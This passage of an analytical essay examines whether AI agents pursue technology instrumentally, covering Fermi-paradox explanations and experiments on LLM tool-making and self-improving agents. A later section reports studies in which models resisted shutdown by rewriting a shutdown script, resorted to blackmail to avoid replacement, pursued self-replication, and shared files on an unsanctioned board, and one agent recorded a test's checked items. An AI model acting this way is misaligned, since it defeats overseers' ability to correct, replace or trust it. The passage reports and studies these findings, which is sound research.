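In a second group of explanations, advanced agents are common but astronomers would not notice them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the infrared surveys make galaxy-wide civilisations with high energy use unlikely, but do not rule out quiet expansion by machines. The paper mentions a proposal by Davies and Wagner to look for alien objects in detailed images of the Moon, a search that would not depend on waste heat.

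Better efficiency alone does not hide a Dyson sphere. An agent that gets twice as much done with each unit of energy can still use every unit, and then it gives off just as much heat. But it could give off that heat at a lower temperature. By the earlier formula, a sphere with a radius 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would have a temperature of about 39 kelvin and shine most brightly at about 74 micrometres, well beyond the longest wavelength WISE could detect, 22 micrometres.

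An agent that valued computing might have a good reason to build a cold sphere around its star. At Landauer's limit, a computer at 39 kelvin could erase ten times as many bits with the same energy as one at 394 kelvin. But the colder sphere would need 10,000 times the area, and it would still block most of the star's visible light, so a search for missing stars might detect it.

Machines that leave most stars alone would be much harder to find. They would also let nearly all the available energy escape, which would be odd for an agent that wants as much as it can get. Quiet expansion is more plausible for agents that want to explore, watch or guard a region than for agents that want to make as many paperclips as possible.

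### Reasons to stay small

Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that exponential growth may not be sustainable. Civilisations that try it could collapse before they spread through the galaxy, while those that survive would have learned to limit their growth. Their argument is based partly on human societies that ran short of resources.

This explanation works only if growth almost stops. A civilisation that started with one star and increased its number of stars by one part in a million each year could reach 100 billion stars in about 25 million years, if travel time allowed. That is a small fraction of the galaxy's age, and the growth rate would be too low to notice in a human economy. Shortages at home might even give a civilisation a reason to expand to other stars.

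A civilisation might also remain invisible because its goals are limited. A civilisation that wanted a fixed number of comfortable lives, or an agent that wanted to calculate one number, could improve its technology until its aims were secure and then stop. This behaviour would fit much of Bostrom's claim about technology. Impatience is a less convincing reason to stay at one star, since even an agent with a 1% discount rate might settle its own galaxy.

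### Waiting for a colder universe

The aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through a hot season, is that some agents might have gathered resources and then stopped using them. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) bases this idea on Landauer's limit. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 kelvin and is cooling as the universe expands. If a computer has to release its heat into that radiation, each unit of energy will allow far more computing later. The paper's estimate is that an agent that waited long enough could do about 10³⁰ times as much.

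The reasoning resembles that of the astronomers who waited for computers to improve, except that here the improvement comes from physics. It applies only to extremely patient agents whose main aim is computing.

Charles Bennett, one of the founders of the theory of reversible computing, rejects the physics of the aestivation hypothesis in a 2019 paper with Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel, *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They reply that a computer does not have to release the disorder from erased bits into the background radiation. Today's universe contains enormous amounts of matter that is not yet as disordered as it could be, and this matter can absorb one bit of disorder for each bit erased, at any background temperature. Waiting does not increase how much disorder it can absorb.

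If they are right, an agent gains very little by postponing its computing, so the main reason for aestivation disappears. Even without this objection, the hypothesis has trouble explaining the silence. Stars are burning fuel that a patient agent would want to keep, and the expansion of space is carrying galaxies out of reach. An agent planning to wait would therefore benefit from putting out the stars and collecting matter first, and astronomers might see the result.

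### Why a hostile AI would not explain the silence

An AI system that destroyed its makers could still build Dyson spheres and probes as well as they could have, and perhaps sooner. So if civilisations disappear because their AI systems destroy them, as people sometimes suggest, that could explain why no biological aliens have arrived, but not the absence of Dyson spheres or probes.

Suppose λ is 100 and AI systems replace their makers in 80 cases. If half of those systems expand visibly, a search should find about 40 of them, even if none of the 20 surviving biological civilisations expands. The chance of seeing none would be almost zero. An AI takeover therefore reduces λq only if the AIs are less likely to build than the civilisations they replaced.

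Disasters that leave nothing behind could reduce the expected number of visible civilisations, but they would have to destroy almost every civilisation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord note that the self-destruction of 99% of civilisations would do little to resolve the Fermi paradox. If a million had arisen within view, 10,000 would remain. For even a 5% chance of seeing none, at most about three in a million could survive and build visibly. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord also conclude that the silence gives no good reason for pessimism about humanity's own survival, since the expected number of visible civilisations may simply be small.

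An AI could leave no visible engineering if it destroyed its makers and then broke down, perhaps because it still depended on their power stations and chip factories. It could also reach a modest goal and stop expanding. But if civilisations are common, one of these outcomes would have to follow almost every takeover to explain why we see nothing. An AI that could maintain itself and wanted as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to stop at one planet.

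## Tool-making by language-model agents

Researchers can experiment on today's AI agents, which they can't do with the history of Tasmania or a distant civilisation. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. Most of these agents can write and run programs, and a program that makes later work easier is a small piece of new technology. Since 2023, researchers have built many agents that make their own tools, and the tools often help. This supports the usefulness claim, at least for the tasks the researchers tried. It is weaker evidence for the pursuit claim, because an agent may make tools only when told to.

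### Four tests

An experiment would be good evidence for the pursuit claim if an agent passed four tests:

- It makes a tool without anyone asking for one or suggesting it.
- It gives up something now, such as time or part of its budget, for a later benefit.
- It keeps the tool and uses it on later tasks.
- It behaves this way under goals that have little in common.

An agent that makes tools on request may only be following instructions. Making a tool that becomes useful within a minute takes very little foresight, and an agent that discards a script after one use may just have been writing out the steps of its reasoning. If an agent makes tools only when fixing software, the habit may be specific to programming and have little to do with goals in general.

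Counting the tools an agent builds is not enough to test Bostrom's prediction, because he would also expect an agent not to build a tool it would use only once.

### From a function to a library

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three roles. OpenAI's GPT-4 makes the tools. Given three solved examples of one kind of problem, it writes a function, a short reusable program, meant to solve them. If the function crashes, GPT-4 reads the error message and tries again. It then tests the function on three more examples by turning each question into a function call and checking the answer. If the answers are right, it packages the function with these examples of how to use it. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, solves new problems by copying the examples and filling in the function's inputs. A "dispatcher", also GPT-3.5 Turbo, searches the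 stored tools for one that fits each new problem. It picked the right tool about 95% of the time.

GPT-4 wrote a function that solves puzzles about the order of five objects by trying all 120 possible orders and keeping the one that fits the clues. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 66% of these puzzles by reasoning step by step and 80% with the function. Its score on scheduling meetings rose from 19% to 100% with a tool. Making the tools was harder than using them. Across six kinds of problem, GPT-4 made a working tool in 25 of 30 attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in 15 and failed every time on three of the six kinds, mainly because its functions worked only for the examples it had seen.

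Cai and colleagues decided in advance that GPT-4 would make tools and that the system would store them, so their results show only how useful the tools were. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave their agent, Voyager, more freedom. Voyager plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program to carry it out, runs the program and revises it for up to four rounds. Another copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task is done. Successful programs go into a library, indexed by their descriptions, where new programs can call them. For each new task, the system retrieves the five most relevant programs.

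Wang and colleagues tested how much the library helped by putting the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and giving it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds it needed.

| Task | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 36 (one attempt failed) | 19 |
| Golden sword | 30 | 18 |
| Lava bucket | 27 | 21 |
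| Compass | 26 | 18 |

AutoGPT, another agent, succeeded in four of 12 attempts when it could use Voyager's library and in none without it. So an agent can benefit from tools that it did not make, as the comparison between making and buying would suggest. The library was less useful early in the game, and Voyager made its first stone tool slightly sooner without it. With the library, however, Voyager reached iron tools in 21 rounds instead of 29. Only the version with the library made a diamond tool, which it did in one run of three.

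Voyager keeps its tools because its researchers designed it to. Its instructions to GPT-4 include the sentence "Your function will be reused for building more complex functions." The researchers also gave it the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible. That goal rewards better equipment almost by definition, so Voyager is poor evidence about agents with other goals.

### How many uses repay a tool

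By the earlier break-even condition, a tool is worthwhile if the number of uses times the saving on each exceeds the cost of making it. Cai and colleagues report that a call to GPT-4 cost over 15 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Count the cheap call as one unit and the expensive one as 15, and suppose that making a tool takes k calls to GPT-4. Solving n problems then costs 15n if GPT-4 answers them all, and 15k + n if it makes a tool for the cheaper model. The tool saves money when

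n > 15k/14

If the function and its tests both work the first time, making the tool takes two calls (k = 2), and by the third problem the tool has saved more calls than it took to make. If errors raise k to 8, that point comes at the ninth problem. GPT-4 made a working tool for the ordering puzzles in only three of five attempts. If every attempt took eight calls, including the failures, a working tool would take about 13 calls on average, and it would have saved more than that by the fifteenth problem.

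The calculation treats all calls as equally long, although the calls that make a tool include a growing record of earlier errors. It also treats the answers as equally good, but on the ordering puzzles GPT-4 alone was right 89% of the time and the cheaper model with the tool 80%. Compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, the tool saves nothing but makes the answers much more accurate.

*Advanced Tool Learning and Selection System (ATLASS)* (2025) reports the dollar costs of a similar system. A request cost about 10.1 cents on average when the system had to make a tool and 6.2 cents when it already had one, so storing a tool saves money from its second use. Whether a tool is worth making depends on what an answer would cost without one. If that cost were seven cents, the tool would pay for itself by the sixth request, but at six cents it never would.

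These numbers are tiny compared with the decades of research considered earlier. An agent with 20 similar tasks may already have good reason to improve its software tools, even if it is too impatient to wait for a new chip factory.

### Making tools during a task

Alita, a general-purpose agent from 2025, starts with few tools. When it receives a question, it checks whether it needs a tool it doesn't have, then searches the web for free software, writes a script and tests it in a separate environment. It saves working scripts in a standard format so that it and other agents can reuse them. *Phronix* (2026), which describes a later system that also keeps its tools between tasks, reports that Alita answered 75% of questions correctly at the first attempt on GAIA, a test of practical tasks such as finding facts on the web. Alita's score rises to 87% if a question counts as solved when any of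 three attempts is right.

OpenAI's Deep Research, which relies on tools that its developers chose, scored 67% on GAIA. But *Autogenesis* (2026) warns that published GAIA scores come from systems with different models, tools and budgets, so the gap between Deep Research and Alita doesn't show how much Alita gained by making tools. Alita's designers also made it a standard step for the system to check whether it needs a tool.

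Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Live-SWE-agent*, using an agent that fixes faults in real software. The agent starts with only the ability to type commands, and writes scripts for jobs such as searching and editing files. The researchers compared three versions on 50 problems, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model.

| Version | Problems solved | Tools made per problem |
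|---|---|---|
| No instruction to make tools | 31 | 0 |
| Instruction at the start | 32 | 2.92 |
| Instruction at the start and a reminder after every step | 38 | 3.28 |

The initial instruction led to almost three tools per problem but only one more solution, which could easily be luck. With reminders, the agent made about one extra tool for every three problems and solved six more. Xia and colleagues think the reminders led it to design tools that suited each problem better. Looking back over its work may instead have helped the agent directly, whether or not it then made a tool. They could test this by reminding the agent to reflect without mentioning tools.

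On the full set of 500 problems, the agent with instructions and reminders solved 377 instead of 353. The average cost per problem rose from 56 to 68 cents, or about $2.50 per additional solution. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, the gain was 17 problems and the cost fell slightly. On a harder set of problems, the agent solved 45.8%, compared with 43.6% for an agent with hand-made tools.

Weaker models can do worse when they make tools. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 44% of the 50 problems without the tool-making instructions and 14% with them. Xia and colleagues found that it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. A tool that helps one agent may therefore do another more harm than good, even when both have the same goal.

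The agent is instructed that it "should at least create a simple edit tool" and reminded that having basic commands is no reason not to make more. The version without these instructions is therefore more relevant to the pursuit claim. It could still write and run scripts, yet the table lists zero tools for it. Xia and colleagues describe this version as lacking tool creation, so the zero may follow from that definition rather than from a count. The agent also loses all its tools at the end of each problem, and Xia and colleagues propose letting it keep them, among other extensions.

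### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine makes improvements that last. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice and use tests instead.

The system starts with one programming agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent studies the record of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive. The underlying language model stays the same.

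After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made every change, so improvements to later agents could not help produce further ones. The other had no archive and built each round on the latest agent. The full system beat both, which suggests that better tools helped the agents make still better ones, roughly as the earlier calculations with steady growth assumed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SWE-bench problems were probably in the models' training data, but the same model powered the agents before and after the changes, so this can't easily explain the whole gain.

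Xia and colleagues put the cost of one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench at about $22,000. If its gain of 30 percentage points held for other software problems and the final agent cost no more to run, an owner with 500 problems would solve 150 more of them, at about $147 each. An owner with 100,000 problems would pay about 73 cents for each additional problem solved. A cheaper substitute could make this investment unnecessary. On a shared set of 60 problems, Xia and colleagues report that their own agent, which needs no preparation, solved 39 and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32. However, they took the second figure from earlier work and did not run both systems under the same conditions.

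*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. A mediocre agent can therefore be worth developing if its successors are good. This preference for long-term results comes from a selection rule that people wrote. In the Darwin Gödel Machine too, the researchers decided to pay for the run, told the agents to modify themselves and fixed the rules of the archive, which the agents could not change.

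### Skills that made agents worse

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests written skills, which are folders of instructions that may also contain scripts. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity, with skills that people selected for each task. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, these skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also told the agent to write its own skills, which a fresh session of the same agent then used.

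| Model | No skills | Its own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none, partly because the agents often ignored the skills. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs that used GPT-5.5 or Gemini, and in 10 of them the agent never opened the skills. In one run with Claude, writing the skill took up the time the agent needed for the task.

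Some skills presented errors as fact. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, so the agents using it applied a conversion and submitted a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept that reading, so the benchmark was partly at fault. The clearest success was also weak evidence of learning, because the agent had written its skill inside the test environment and recorded the particular items the test would check, which would not help with any other task.

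Voyager stored only programs that had already worked, whereas these agents had to write their skills before solving anything, which may explain much of the difference. Each skill also had very few chances to save more effort than it took to write. *SoK* (2026) reports that in an earlier edition of SkillsBench, with other tasks and models, self-written skills lowered the average by only 1.3 points. The size of the loss is uncertain, but self-written skills didn't raise the average in either edition. An agent that could foresee these results and was free to choose would have started the task without writing skills first.

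### Improving the systems that train AI

Some agents improve the process that produces them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to write programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator program that scores the results. Gemini then proposes changes, the evaluator scores them, and the best programs become the basis for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection.

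*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes two results from AlphaEvolve. The system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also achieved an average speedup of 23% in a piece of code used to train Gemini. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this second improvement helps to produce AlphaEvolve's successors. Google reported that the speedup reduced Gemini's training time by only about 1%, which implies that the code accounted for about a twentieth of that time.

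*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes a similar task, in which Claude models receive code for training a small AI model and have to speed up that code. Claude and AlphaEvolve both worked on problems that people had chosen. AlphaEvolve would presumably have searched for slower code if the evaluator had rewarded it.

All of the systems above make or improve tools because people told them to, so none meets the criterion of acting without being asked. The table shows how they do on the other three criteria.

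| System | Pays now for later use | Keeps tools for later tasks | Range of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Language Models as Tool Makers | By design | By design | Six kinds of problem |
| Voyager | Very little | By design | Exploring a game |
| Alita | Mostly for the current question | By design | General questions |
| Live-SWE-agent | Only within one problem | No | Fixing software |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | By design | By design | Programming |
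| SkillsBench agents | On instruction | For the same task | Eight fields |
| AlphaEvolve | By design | By design | Anything a program can score |

### Behaviour that nobody requested

Other experiments test whether models pursue instrumental goals that the researchers did not ask for. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on people's ratings of their answers. In one case, a model told to make money started to pursue self-replication. Bostrom had this kind of step from a final goal to an instrumental one in mind, but self-replication has more to do with survival and resources than with better technology. A model's response to a written scenario is also weak evidence of what it would do if pursuing the instrumental goal used up its own budget.

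Later tests have also mostly concerned survival. In 2025 Palisade Research told agents working through maths problems that their computer would soon shut down, and some OpenAI models rewrote the shutdown script so that they could continue. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that this stopped when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. The agents may have interpreted their original instructions as giving priority to finishing the problems.

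In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic came closer to varying the goal. It placed models in a fictional company, gave them goals that sometimes conflicted with the company's, and let them learn that the company planned to replace them. Several models resorted to blackmail whether or not the goals conflicted. This suggests that an instrumental goal can appear under more than one final goal, although Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other ways to avoid replacement. The scenario did not require the models to invent anything.

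METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had shared messages and files on an unsanctioned board. This is more relevant to technology than blackmail is, because sharing files can help agents with later work. But a single evaluation isn't enough to establish whether agents with unrelated goals would do the same.

To test whether agents invest for the future, researchers also need to vary how many tasks the agents expect to do. *GenericAgent* (2026) takes a step in this direction by giving an agent nine rounds of similar research tasks on the software site GitHub and tracking how much text it has to process in each. The agent turns its experience into a written procedure that leaves out its earlier false starts. But its designers built it to do this, and all the agents face the same nine rounds. No experiment described here compares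 how many tools agents make without prompting when they are told that one task remains and when they are told that 100 do.

### Instruction, imitation and reward

Instructions are enough to explain nearly all the tool-making in these studies, and they are often very direct. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) orders the model to create a "powerful and high-quality" tool. *ReCreate* (2026) tells one agent to improve another's tools so that it performs better on future tasks, which also gives the agent a reason to invest in them. The agents might have done the same without instructions, so these results are not evidence for or against the pursuit claim.

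A second explanation is that the agents imitate programmers. Language models learn from huge amounts of code by programmers, who often write small scripts to save themselves work. Most of the tools that Live-SWE-agent made are of this kind, for viewing, searching and editing files. Others are more specialised, such as one that reads files in MARC, a format for library catalogues. These show some ability to fit a tool to a problem, but programmers also write specialised tools, so imitation could explain these too.

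Imitation could still produce behaviour that closely resembles Bostrom's prediction. If people with many different aims make tools because tools are useful, a model that imitates people will pick up the habit. The habit should be less dependable where there is no human example to imitate. For instance, an agent that runs as a thousand instances might benefit from a tool for comparing their memories, which no human programmer has ever needed.

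Developers also train many models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to finished tasks. If writing a script helps a model finish a task, training makes it more likely to write scripts. But when each training task starts with a clean workspace, saving a tool for the next task earns no reward. This training should produce agents that are good at making tools for the current task but unlikely to keep them for later ones. Developers could change that by training agents on long series of tasks in which files carry over from one task to the next.

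An agent with such training might really plan ahead, since reward could teach it to plan. Reward and planning are therefore not strict alternatives. A planner differs from an agent that repeats previously rewarded habits because it weighs a tool's future uses in a situation it has not met before.

### An experiment that could separate them

Suppose researchers give an agent a series of similar tasks, a fixed budget of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and a folder for its files, but do not mention tools. Each task takes 10,000 tokens without a tool. A tool that takes 60,000 tokens to write reduces this to 4,000, so it saves 6,000 per task and makes up for the tokens spent writing it after ten tasks. The researchers tell the agent truthfully how many tasks remain, and vary the number from one to 40.

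The researchers also vary how many tokens it takes to make the tool, perhaps by charging a token fee for each saved program. With 15 tasks left, the 60,000-token tool is worth making because it reduces the total for the series from 150,000 tokens to 120,000. A fee of 60,000 tokens would raise that total to 180,000, so the agent should do the tasks by hand. In another version, the researchers tell the agent that they will empty the folder after each task, so no tool is worth making, however many tasks remain.

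| Explanation | Tools without any mention of them | Effect of more remaining tasks | Effect of emptying the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Few or none | None | None |
| Imitation | Where programmers usually make them | Some, if the situation is familiar | Little |
| Reward for single tasks | If they help with the current task | None | None |
| Planning | When the saving exceeds the cost | More tools | No tools |

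Imitation is the hardest explanation to rule out, because programmers also write more scripts when they expect to repeat a job, and they often say so in the text that models learn from. The researchers could therefore add tasks that don't resemble programming, such as an invented game in which an agent can spend several turns breeding a plant that makes later harvests larger. A planner should follow the same break-even rule in that game, while an imitator would have few examples to draw on.

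If agents made a tool in 30% of runs with few tasks left and 60% of runs with many, the experiment would need only about 40 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The researchers would then repeat it with goals as different as possible, such as sorting museum records, finding prime numbers, and delivering one message quickly, for which a planner should make no tools.

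Changing the prompt changes the agent's task, but perhaps not its final goal. If training has given a model one underlying goal, such as pleasing its user, then the same behaviour under 20 different prompts is still evidence about only that goal. A stronger experiment would train several copies of one model, each on a different reward unrelated to tools, and then compare how they invest in tool-making. Using small models would make this affordable, but GPT-5-Nano's results suggest that a model can be too small to make useful tools even when asked to.
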